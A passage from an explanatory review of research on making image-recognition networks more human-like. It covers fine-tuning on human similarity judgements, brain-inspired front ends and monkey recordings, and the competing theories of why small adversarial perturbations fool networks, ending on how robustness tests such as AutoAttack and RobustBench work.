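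3. Apply this "teacher" to ImageNet and sort the photographs into clusters. Draw ten million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
4. Record the teacher's probabilities for the three possible pairs in each set.
5. Fine-tune another network, the student, to give the same probabilities.

Step 2 raised the SigLIP network's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

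In step 5, the student's loss on one set of three pictures is

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)

where the p's are the teacher's probabilities and the q's are the student's. If the teacher gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.20, and it falls to zero when the two agree. A further penalty grows as the student's weights move away from their starting values, which helps it keep what it already knows.

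The researchers collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. When the three pictures came from three different categories, the original networks matched the majority answer 35% to 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned networks 66% to 69%. A single person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The fine-tuned networks were also less certain about the sets that people took longer to answer, which was hardly true of the original networks.

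Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the new representations were more useful by freezing the networks and training new last layers. With a single labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of pet breeds. Accuracy also rose for every network on BREEDS, a group of tests in which the category "dog" might contain Dalmatians and schnauzers in training but poodles and German shepherds in the test. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

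The results on damaged images were weaker. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points under noise, blur and similar damage, and by 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, but the SigLIP networks got slightly worse on both. A table in the supplement lists accuracy on damaged images as 34.3% for an ordinary vision transformer and 72.3% for a fine-tuned one. The 34.3% comes from another group's survey, and most of the gap probably reflects a difference in how the two groups measured accuracy, since the average gain in the researchers' own before-and-after tests was only 1.8 points.

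In this work, "robustness" means handling unusual and damaged photographs. ImageNet-A's photographs are called natural adversarial examples, but nobody altered them to fool a particular network, so the results don't show whether the networks resist deliberate attacks.

### How much of the gain is human

In the most important control, reported in the supplement, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure without step 2, so the teacher was an ordinary SigLIP network that had never been fitted to human answers. The table shows how often the students gave the same answer as most people on pictures from three different categories. CapPa is a network that learned by writing captions.

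| Student | Before fine-tuning | Teacher without human answers | Teacher fitted to human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT trained on ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

The human answers clearly made the networks more human-like but mattered much less for accuracy with one example per category. Students of the human-fitted teacher did better than students of the ordinary teacher in 80 of 110 comparisons, which is a statistically reliable advantage. But the gap between the two groups was much smaller than the gap between either group and the original networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that the gain came largely from the teacher network and the method of copying it.

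Most of the improvement therefore came from a weaker network learning from a stronger one. The ordinary teacher also reflects human knowledge, because it learned from images that people had paired with text. The control isolates the contribution of the odd-one-out answers, which is real but small.

Two other controls show that the training method matters as much as the source of the answers. The students did consistently and substantially worse when the researchers chose the three pictures at random. When the researchers fine-tuned two networks directly on the real human judgements from THINGS, accuracy with one ImageNet example per category almost always fell below the original network's, whatever the settings, apparently because the networks overfitted to a small set of pictures.

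Muttenthaler and colleagues see a larger human contribution on BREEDS, where some students beat the teacher on one of the four tests. A network that started from random weights and trained only on the simulated judgements did almost as well as the pretrained ones on two of the tests. With one example per category on ImageNet, the same network reached about 27%, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP network of the same size. BREEDS tests what the simulated judgements teach, which is which animals and objects belong together. Its categories and the pictures used in the judgements also both come from ImageNet, so the student had already compared photographs of the breeds that the test treats as new.

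### Judgements about appearance

People can also judge similarity by how pictures look. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,000 sets of three computer-generated pictures. Each set contains a reference and two variations that usually show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. Six to ten people judged which variation was more like the reference, and the dataset includes only the sets on which they all agreed.

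The researchers fine-tuned several pretrained networks with the loss

max(0, 0.05 − gap)

where the gap is how much farther the rejected variation is from the reference than the chosen one, as the network measures distance. With a gap of 0.02 the loss is 0.03, and once the gap reaches 0.05 the network has nothing more to gain from that set.

The fine-tuned networks beat the originals in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting, 27 of 36 on estimating depth, and 16 of 20 on segmentation, which means deciding which kind of object each pixel belongs to. The older network, DINO, improved on every segmentation measure. DINOv2 improved on some datasets and got worse on others, and Sundaram and colleagues point out that its earlier training had included three of the five datasets.

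The gain in counting surprised the researchers, since nobody had asked the raters to count. They suggest that the pictures explain it, because the number of objects varies in many of the sets. If so, the training rewarded attention to the number of objects, and a dataset without that variation might not have helped.

The fine-tuned networks mostly failed to improve on ordinary classification, and Sundaram and colleagues report that accuracy often fell on datasets of flowers and pets. Someone judging by pose and layout would see a beagle and a basset hound sitting the same way as nearly the same picture, so training on such judgements could make it harder for a network to tell breeds apart. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues' method greatly improved DINOv2 on pets. The two groups tested classification differently, but both used human similarity judgements, so knowing that a network is "more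 human-like" is not enough to predict which tasks will improve. Sundaram and colleagues also found that NIGHTS helped much more than THINGS or BAPPS, a dataset of judgements about distorted image patches.

One of the networks, SynCLR, had already learned from generated images, so its gains can't come from seeing such images for the first time. This comparison doesn't show whether the gains depend on the human answers, which could be tested by training on the same images with randomly chosen answers.

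The order of training also matters. *Beginning with You* (2025) trained an image network first on the NIGHTS judgements and then on matching images to text, which improved the final network. Training on the judgements last made its accuracy collapse. Apparently, a network can build on human judgements more easily than it can learn them late without losing other knowledge.

### Looking where people look

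Thomas Fel and colleagues (2022) used people's judgements of which parts of a photograph are important for recognising the object. Most of these judgements came from ClickMe, a dataset that Linsley and colleagues published in 2019. During training, Fel and colleagues computed an attribution map for the network, like the ones that exposed the X-ray markers, and added a penalty for differences between it and the human map. A network that recognised cows by the grass would incur this penalty whenever people had marked the head and horns. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes the method, called the neural harmonizer, as bringing networks closer to human strategies while maintaining their accuracy.

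Training a network on maps of where people look comes closer than training it on similarity judgements to correcting which cues it uses. But a map shows only where a cue is, so a network could attend to a cow's head, as people do, and respond only to the texture of the hair. To test whether the human maps themselves matter, researchers could pair each photograph with another photograph's map, which would keep the extra training penalty but remove the information about where people looked in that photograph.

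Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 networks and found that those with representations very like or very unlike people's learned better from few examples than those in between. The most human-like networks also performed better under distribution shift and on natural photographs that are hard for networks.

The curve means that a network doesn't need human-like organisation to learn well from few examples. But the 491 networks differ in their training images, size and design, so the curve can't show what increasing similarity alone would do. If it did apply to a single network during training, a network that started out unlike people would get worse before it got better.

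### A model of the visual cortex at the front

Some researchers build features of the brain directly into a network instead of training the network to develop them. Many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, respond to an edge of a particular width and orientation at a particular place. Joel Dapello and colleagues (2020) replaced the first layers of convolutional networks with a model of V1. Its filters were based on measurements of real cells and stayed fixed during training. The model also added random noise to its responses, because real cells' responses to the same image vary.

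VOneNets place a model of V1, the primary visual cortex, in front of a standard image-recognition network. Adding the V1 model to a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy under several kinds of small adversarial attack from 16.4% to 51.1%. Accuracy on damaged images barely changed, from 38.8% to 40.0%, and accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 75.6% to 71.7%.

The gain against attacks is now in doubt. Most attacks use the network's gradient to choose which way to change each pixel, so if something in the network distorts the gradient, the attack fails even though the network is no safer. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to test seven VOneNets with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradient. They had to drop all seven because AutoAttack would not run on them, and they suggest that the earlier results may have overestimated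 the networks' robustness. This doesn't prove that the networks were weak, but it leaves the original figures without independent support.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added the stages of vision that come before V1, in the retina and the relay station that follows it. Their model first computes the contrast between each point and the average brightness around it. A point of brightness 60 where the average is 50 has a contrast of (60 − 50) / 50 = 0.2. If the light doubles, the values become 120 and 100 and the contrast is still 0.2. The next filters subtract the signal around each point from the signal at that point, and one of the model's two pathways also evens out differences in contrast.

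They trained each network design four times on Tiny ImageNet and tested the networks on images damaged in 75 ways. The gains in the table are relative, so a 20% gain would raise a network's accuracy from 25% to 30%.

| Front end | ResNet-18, gain on damaged images | VGG-16, gain on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina model | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Retina model, then V1 model | 18.1% | 20.7% |

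With both models in front, the networks kept 96.0% and 96.6% of their original accuracy on clean images. The gains add up, which Piper and colleagues take as a sign that the two stages protect against different things. The size of the effect depends on the rest of the network, though. Among the types of damage, the combined front end handled blur worst with ResNet-18 and best with VGG-16.

These gains may not come from imitating the eye. A step that cancels changes in brightness and contrast will help with damage of that kind, whether or not eyes do the same. Lu and colleagues got similar protection by deleting faint patterns from the training images. To separate the effect of biology from that of plain filtering, researchers would need to test a front end with the same normalisation but filters unlike any in a retina or V1. Piper and colleagues tested only clean and damaged images, so their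 results don't show whether their networks resist attacks.

### Training on recordings from monkeys

Dapello and colleagues (2022) next used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques. This is a late stage of visual processing whose activity predicts very well which objects a monkey or person will recognise. They fine-tuned a network so that one of its late layers responded to pictures as the monkeys' cells did, while the network continued to classify objects. They trained many networks this way, which matched the cells to varying degrees, and checked the match on animals whose recordings they had not used in training.

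The more closely a network matched the monkey recordings, the more its mistakes resembled people's and the better it resisted attack. Both improvements carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. If the recordings had only reduced overfitting to the training images, the benefit should have extended to those objects too. The experiment therefore favours the view that the network learned something specific from the monkeys, but it also means that protecting a network for general use would take recordings for many more objects.

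In an earlier experiment, by contrast, the gains did not depend on real brain activity. Federer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify objects while their intermediate layers imitated recordings from monkey visual cortex. The networks became modestly more accurate and were less affected by wrong training labels. Performance also improved when the researchers replaced the recordings with random data that had the same overall statistics. Similarly, scrambled speech worked in Boyuan Chen and colleagues' experiment with spoken labels.

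Federer and colleagues measured accuracy and the effect of faulty labels, while Dapello and colleagues measured resistance to attacks and how human-like the networks' mistakes were. Training on any complicated target could therefore have a general benefit, and training on real recordings a specific one as well. But random data with matched statistics is an easy control to run, and without it the claim that brain-like structure protects a network is hard to accept.

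### Whether human-like networks resist attacks

The largest direct test compares existing networks. Hoak and colleagues took 144 networks from Brain-Score, a public library that rates networks on how well they match recordings from the primate visual cortex, how well they match human behaviour, and how they do on "engineering" tests such as accuracy on damaged images. They averaged each network's scores within these three groups, 105 tests in all, and attacked the networks with AutoAttack at three strengths. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average explains, where 100% would mean that the average predicts robustness perfectly. The attack limits are in brightness steps out of 255.

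| Average score | Limit of 0.25 steps | Limit of 0.5 steps | Limit of 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At a limit of one brightness step, none of the three relations was statistically significant. The best predictor at the weakest setting was the engineering average, which mostly measures accuracy on unusual pictures rather than resemblance to people. These attacks are also very weak, since AutoAttack users normally allow larger changes. Hoak and colleagues chose small limits so that the networks' scores would differ enough to compare.

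Some individual tests predicted robust accuracy much better than the averages did. Networks that handle texture more as primates do tended to be more robust, while networks that can recognise objects whose overall structure is broken up tended to be less robust. Within every group, some tests correlated positively with robustness and others negatively, which could explain why the averages predict so little. Hoak and colleagues conclude that matching human vision on the right tests might be a new way to make networks robust.

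That conclusion goes further than the evidence. With 105 tests, about five would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance even if nothing tested were related to robustness. Some of the 144 networks were also adversarially trained, which makes networks robust and changes how they respond to texture. A few such networks could produce a link between texture and robustness even if human-like processing of texture does not itself make networks more robust. Dapello and colleagues' experiment with brain recordings is better evidence because the researchers themselves changed how similar the networks were to the brain.

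Changes that improve a network's accuracy can also make it less human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that vision transformers agreed less with human judgements of distorted pictures when they were larger, trained for longer, regularised more strongly or trained on more heavily altered images, all of which usually improve classification. But these judgements concern how bad a distortion looks, and a network could agree less with people about that while still representing lizards as more similar to other animals than to fruit.

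## Theories of why tiny changes to an image fool networks

Few of the training experiments included a serious attack, and those that did don't explain why attacks work. Researchers still disagree about why. Five of their explanations matter here because they imply different things for a network that learned more cues.

### Faint cues that do predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint patterns an attacker alters in a photograph are often real evidence of its category. These patterns predict the category in both the training images and new ones, so training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

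Their definitions use two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. They use the word whether or not a network encodes the number, so it includes what this discussion has called cues. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

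average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach ≥ γ

where δ is any change within the attacker's limit. Features that meet the first condition but not the second are non-robust.

In the cow example, the green of the ground had a value of 1 for cows and −1 for other animals, and the horns had 0.1 and −0.1. After scaling, both have a usefulness of 1. An attacker who can move each original value by 0.2 lowers the usefulness of the green to 0.8 and that of the horns to 1 − 0.2/0.1 = −1. The green is therefore a robust feature and the horns are a non-robust one, although only the horns would identify a cow in the desert.

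The main experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new category for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every cat into a dog.
3. Change the image's pixels slightly until the network gives the new category.
4. Label the image with the new category, and train a fresh network on the whole collection.

Nearly every image in this collection looks mislabelled to a person. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The fixed rule is the harder test. If it labelled cats as dogs, for example, a network that learned from ears and whiskers would call every normal cat a dog.

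In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the network's representation of it matched that of the original. The new images therefore offered fewer cues to learn from, mostly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on them produced a network with good accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they built the images from an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

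They also analysed a simple case in which each category forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The best classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, so a number that hardly varies can get a very large weight. Adversarial training against small attacks replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's limit. In the generative version of the cow example, the green had a variance of 0.25 and the horns 0.0025, so their weights were 4 and 40. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variances become about 0.43 and 0.12, and the weights about 2.3 and 0.9. The classifier now relies mainly on the green ground, which makes it harder to attack but worse in the desert.

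### Replies to the experiment

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, points out that a small change towards "dog" may add a trace of the visible dog cues as well as the faint ones. Goh trained a simple classifier using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It scored 23.5% after training on the images with random labels, so visible cues explain some of the 63.3%. After training on the images with fixed-rule labels, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so this objection doesn't affect the 43.7%.

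In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on normal test images. So learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the images contain faint cues. This objection is weaker against Ilyas and colleagues' version. If a label is random, the unaltered image carries no information about it, so whatever the new network learned must have come from the changes to the pixels.

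The most important reply is Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He changed images so that they fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. These attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule and these images, the newly trained network classified only 2.5% of normal test images correctly. It had learned to match the visible cues to the wrong labels and had learned nothing useful from the changes to the pixels.

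He also built a task with no faint cues. Each image was entirely black or white, apart from a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images gave the wrong answer after a change of only 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

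Ilyas and colleagues accepted this result. They had already said that attacks could have other causes, and argued that attacks would remain possible as long as networks used non-robust features. They also took Nakkiran's attacks as support for their explanation of transfer, in which an image altered to fool one network often fools others. They had trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the related point that it would be odd for other networks to make the same mistake if attacks only exploited the quirks of one training run.

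Standard attacks on photographs therefore seem to change patterns that carry real information. But Nakkiran's results mean that removing those patterns would not make a network safe, and that an explanation of why one attack works may not apply to another attack on the same network.

### Visible changes that the network ignores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are too sensitive to changes that don't affect an image's category and too insensitive to many that do. An invariance-based attack exploits this insensitivity by changing the object while the network's answer stays the same, the reverse of the usual attack.

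"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" shows that, on handwritten digits and ImageNet, the content that defines the category can be changed in almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. If two images produce the same representation, retraining the last layer cannot separate them. This would be a fault in the representation, unlike the Waterbirds failures, which retraining the last layer mostly corrected.

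A network has to ignore some changes, since a cat is still a cat in different lighting. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual loss, cross-entropy, for networks also ignoring changes that matter. The cow example shows how this can happen. Changing a cow's horn value from 0.1 to −0.1, the value for other animals, lowers the trained model's score only from about 4.6 to 4.5, because the model relies almost entirely on the green ground.

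Training networks to resist small changes can make them ignore changes that alter what an image shows. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained this way were easier to fool with invariance-based attacks than networks with no defence. Adversarial training treats every image within the attacker's limit as having the original label. If a short, faint stroke within that limit turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, the training rewards the network for still classifying the image as a 1. Robust accuracy could then rise while the network became worse at detecting a difference that people can see.

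If excessive invariance is the problem, learning more of the visible cues should help. But it wouldn't necessarily protect against changes that people can't see. A network that encodes more cues responds to more kinds of change, so it could make fewer invariance errors but more of the usual adversarial ones.

### Separate cues merged into one

A network may also have all the cues it needs but add them together too early. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that this happens in a small model. Their data contain k kinds of image, each scattered around its own centre in a space of d dimensions. The centres all lie √d from the origin, at right angles to one another. Some kinds have the label +1 and the rest −1. For example, the task might be to separate five kinds of animal from five kinds of vehicle.

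After enough training, each hidden unit that favours +1 has weights close to the average of all the positive centres, and likewise for −1. Apart from a constant factor, the network computes

score = max(0, sum of μⱼ · x over positive kinds) − max(0, sum of μⱼ · x over negative kinds)

where μⱼ is the centre of kind j. This gets almost every ordinary example right. For an image at the centre of one positive kind, the first sum is d and the second is 0.

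An attacker can subtract 1/k of every positive centre from this image and add 1/k of every negative one. If half the kinds are positive, the first sum falls to d/2 and the second rises to d/2, so the image is now on the border between the labels. Each of the k pieces has a length of √d/k, and since they are at right angles their combined length is only

√(k × d/k²) = √(d/k)

A network with a separate unit for each centre can withstand a change of order √d, because each unit detects only the small part of the change that concerns its own centre. Li and colleagues ran a test on artificial data with k = 10 and d = 3,072. At those values, the averaging network fails after a change of about 17.5. Two centres with different labels are about 78 apart, so no classifier could withstand changes of more than about 39 in every direction.

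Finer labels solve the problem in this model. When Li and colleagues train the network to classify images by kind instead of only as +1 or −1, each hidden unit lines up with a single centre. Summing the probabilities of the positive kinds and subtracting those of the negative kinds then gives a two-way classifier that withstands changes of order √d. Li and colleagues also construct a network that classifies every kind correctly but can be fooled by changes of about √(d/k), so the improvement depends on the solution gradient descent finds as well as on the finer labels.

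The proof requires the centres to be exactly at right angles to each other and the number of dimensions to be at least of order k¹⁰. With ten kinds (k = 10), k¹⁰ is ten billion, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Li and colleagues say their conditions may be stricter than necessary. The same averaging appeared in the artificial data with k = 10 and 3,072 dimensions.

The researchers also trained ResNet-18s on real images. Some networks learned only whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, or which half of the CIFAR-10 categories a photograph belonged to, while others learned all ten categories. On both datasets, the networks trained on ten categories withstood PGD attacks better on the two-way task. Because the researchers changed only the labels, this is causal evidence that finer labels help networks resist attacks.

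Standard networks train on far more than two labels, however, with ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet, and attackers can still fool them almost every time within the usual limits on perturbation size. Averaging could still occur within a category, for example if a single unit merged the different appearances of a cat. Li and colleagues cite work in which labels for the parts of an object made networks more robust, which would fit this explanation, but their own experiments don't test it.

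### Too many features in too few dimensions

A network can also lack the room to keep all its features separate. A representation with 100 numbers has only 100 directions at right angles to each other. It can encode more than 100 features if their directions overlap a little, which works well when only a few are present in any one image. Researchers call this superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that turning up one feature also slightly changes others.

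*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks exploit this interference. It used artificial data in which the inputs form k groups, and the right answer is the group with the largest total. The network has to compress all the groups into m numbers before answering. The researchers can recalculate the totals after an attack, so they know whether it fooled the network or changed the right answer.

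To see how such an attack works, suppose a network with two dimensions encodes evidence for "cat" and "lorry" in opposite directions along one axis, and evidence for "dog" and "ship" in opposite directions along the other. The cat score is then the cat evidence minus the lorry evidence, and the dog score is the dog evidence minus the ship evidence.

| | Cat | Dog | Lorry | Ship | Cat score | Dog score |
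|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| After the attack | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

No input changed by more than 0.1 and the cat input is still the largest, but the network now classifies the image as a dog. Adding evidence for a lorry can turn a cat into a dog because of how the network arranges its features. If each group had its own dimension, the scores would be 0.9 for cat and 0.8 for dog, and the attack would fail.

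Stevinson and colleagues derive the general rule. To move an image from class A to class B, the most effective change to input i is proportional to

vᵢ · (v_B − v_A)

where each v is the direction in which the network encodes that input or class. They compared this formula with attacks found by PGD, which knows nothing about the formula. On a scale where 1 means that two changes point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated, the similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97. Random changes scored 0.

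When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When the number of dimensions stayed fixed and classes were added, robust accuracy fell steadily. Interference can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Attacks transferred 94% of the time when the training data forced separate networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, but only 18% of the time when the data allowed many different arrangements.

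The next test used a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers froze it and passed its final representation through a narrow layer before the decision. As the layer shrank from 10 numbers to 2, the network lost a larger share of its accuracy under attack, and attacks transferred more often. Its accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 81% to 54%, so the narrow layer did more than add interference. The experiment shows that packing classes together can make a network easier to attack, but not how much packing occurs in a normal network, which has no such layer.

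Stevinson and colleagues also show that superposition isn't the only cause. They trained a network to add two numbers in clock arithmetic. It encoded its features at right angles, without superposition, yet attackers could fool it by disturbing the wave patterns it used for the sum. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also from 2025, makes a stronger claim in its title.

On this account, a network that learned more features without gaining dimensions would be easier to fool. Adding dimensions should help, provided the network doesn't use them to represent still more features.

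### Concepts that include almost every image

The newest of the five accounts comes from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). It concerns what Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli call a network's perceptual manifold for "cat", which is the set of all possible images to which the network gives a probability of "cat" above a threshold, usually 0.9.

To explore the set, they start with an image of random noise and change its pixels step by step to raise the probability of "cat", stopping when it passes the threshold. They repeat this from many different noise images. To estimate how many dimensions the results occupy, they measure the variance λⱼ of the images along each independent direction and calculate

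dimension = (sum of λⱼ)² / (sum of λⱼ²)

Two directions with equal variance give a dimension of 2. If the variances are 1 and 0.1, the dimension is about 1.2, because the second direction adds little variance.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For a standard network that classified 94.8% of ordinary test images correctly, the set of images it confidently classified as cats had a dimension of about 3,060, and the sets for the other categories were similar. Real photographs of each category had a dimension of about 10 by the same measure, and about 20 by another that uses the distances between neighbouring images. On ImageNet, the sets for a ResNet-50 had a dimension of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. The figures for CLIP were similar, even when the researchers replaced the caption with a string of random letters.

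The more dimensions a set has, the closer it tends to be to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a set shaped like an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions in a space of D:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the set has no extent. Each of these adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term covers the remaining directions, where the image may lie beyond the edge of the set.

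In a toy example with D = 3,072, the radii are drawn at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19. A set with 20 dimensions is then at a squared distance of (3,072 − 20)/6 ≈ 509 from a random image, nearly as far as another random image would be (512). For a set with all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 and the simulation about 50, perhaps because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a round ball. By either figure, the set with all 3,072 dimensions is much closer to every image than the 20-dimensional one.

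### What the correlation shows

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and lower-dimensional sets were farther from random images. The most robust networks' sets still had about 250 dimensions, roughly 25 times as many as photographs have by the same measure. In one of these networks, with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had between 80 and 140 dimensions. Some of the images generated from noise for that network looked like those animals, while all of those for the standard network looked like noise.

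This doesn't show that high dimension causes the weakness. Nobody trained a network to lower the dimension of its sets and then checked whether it became more robust. Most of the robust networks had adversarial training or something similar, which could have lowered the dimension and raised robust accuracy separately. The robust networks are also typically only 60% to 70% confident on images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks, so a threshold of 0.9 picks out a much more extreme set of images for them.

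The measurements of distance and dimension aren't independent either, because a short distance almost automatically produces a high dimension. Random noise spreads over nearly all 3,072 dimensions. If a network needs only a small change to the noise to become confident, the resulting images stay close to where they started and still spread over nearly all of those dimensions.

The comparison with people is inexact because the network's figure comes from every image it would accept, starting from noise, while the human figure comes from photographs that someone collected. People would also accept drawings of cats and photographs with a little noise in every pixel. Nobody has searched the set of images people would accept in the same way, although it is surely much smaller than one that includes pure noise.

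The distances don't match real attacks very well either. The usual CIFAR-10 limit lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to 8/255, so the squared distance is at most 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3. For the networks with the lowest-dimensional sets, the squared distance from noise was about 600, and photographs were only slightly closer. Yet attacks within the limit fool these networks on many images. An attacker only has to push a photograph into some other category, which takes a much smaller change than making the network 90% sure of a particular one.

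The formula also suggests that, with the radii in the toy example, going from 250 dimensions to 20 would raise the squared distance only from about 470 to 509. So the high dimension of a standard network's sets may well help to explain why it is so easy to fool, but it explains less convincingly why the best networks still fail.

### What each account predicts

These theories can all be partly true, and some researchers say their own is only a partial explanation. The researchers still disagree about what a network needs to resist tiny changes to an image.

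| Account | What should help | Effect of learning more cues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Fewer faint cues | Harmful if the new cues are faint |
| Excessive invariance | More of the cues people can see | Helpful against visible changes |
| Feature averaging | Finer labels that keep cues separate | Little, if the network merges them |
| Interference | More dimensions, or fewer features | Harmful if the network stays the same size |
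| High-dimensional concepts | Narrower concepts | Depends on how the network combines them |

The last entry depends on whether a network needs several cues at once to answer "cat". If it does, each additional cue narrows the set of images it calls a cat. But an ordinary last layer adds up the evidence, so strong enough evidence from one cue can make up for the absence of the others. An additional cue may then just give an attacker another way to reach a high score.

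Researchers have tested some of these accounts better than others. Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images, Li and colleagues changed the labels, and Stevinson and colleagues changed the number of dimensions, and in each case robustness changed as predicted. The evidence that high-dimensional concepts make real networks fragile is still only correlational. To test premise 4, an experiment would have to give a network an extra visible, stable cue, hold everything else fixed and measure robust accuracy. None of these experiments did that.

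Adversarial attacks on the joined networks that Zhang and Bottou built could help to separate the interference account from the non-robust features account. Joining networks adds dimensions along with features, so interference shouldn't get worse. But if non-robust features are the main problem, the joined network could be easier to fool, because it would have more faint cues than any of its parts, and training a new last layer only for accuracy wouldn't penalise using them.

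## Robustness measured under deliberate attack

To test whether a network that uses more cues is harder to fool, researchers have to attack it. A failed attack can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was weak. Several defences, including one modelled on human vision, have looked strong only because researchers attacked them badly.

### How the tests work

A test of robustness starts with a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. The most common limit caps the change to each number in the image at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or eight and four brightness steps. Another limit caps the total distance between the original and altered images, usually at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker can spread that distance evenly over all 3,072 numbers, moving each by about 2.3 steps, or change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

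The share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks that Hoak and colleagues used, has no settings to tune, so a researcher cannot weaken it by choosing them badly. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's makers re-tested more than 50 defended networks and often found that the published robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points too high.

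A defence may appear to work only because it distorts the gradient that most attacks follow. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it may also explain the VOneNets' scores. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank a defence only if its gradients are generally not zero, it involves no randomness, and it doesn't run an optimisation while classifying. They say that defences that don't meet these conditions often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

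Even defences that meet these rules need testing against attacks designed for them. One network in the ranking scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once researchers also tried images made to fool the network it was built from. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under further attacks. RobustBench therefore lists the lowest known figure alongside the AutoAttack figure.

A few defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given image. One such network in the CIFAR-10 ranking has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy only to 32.64%, so the proven figure is almost exact. But the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

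### The best scores

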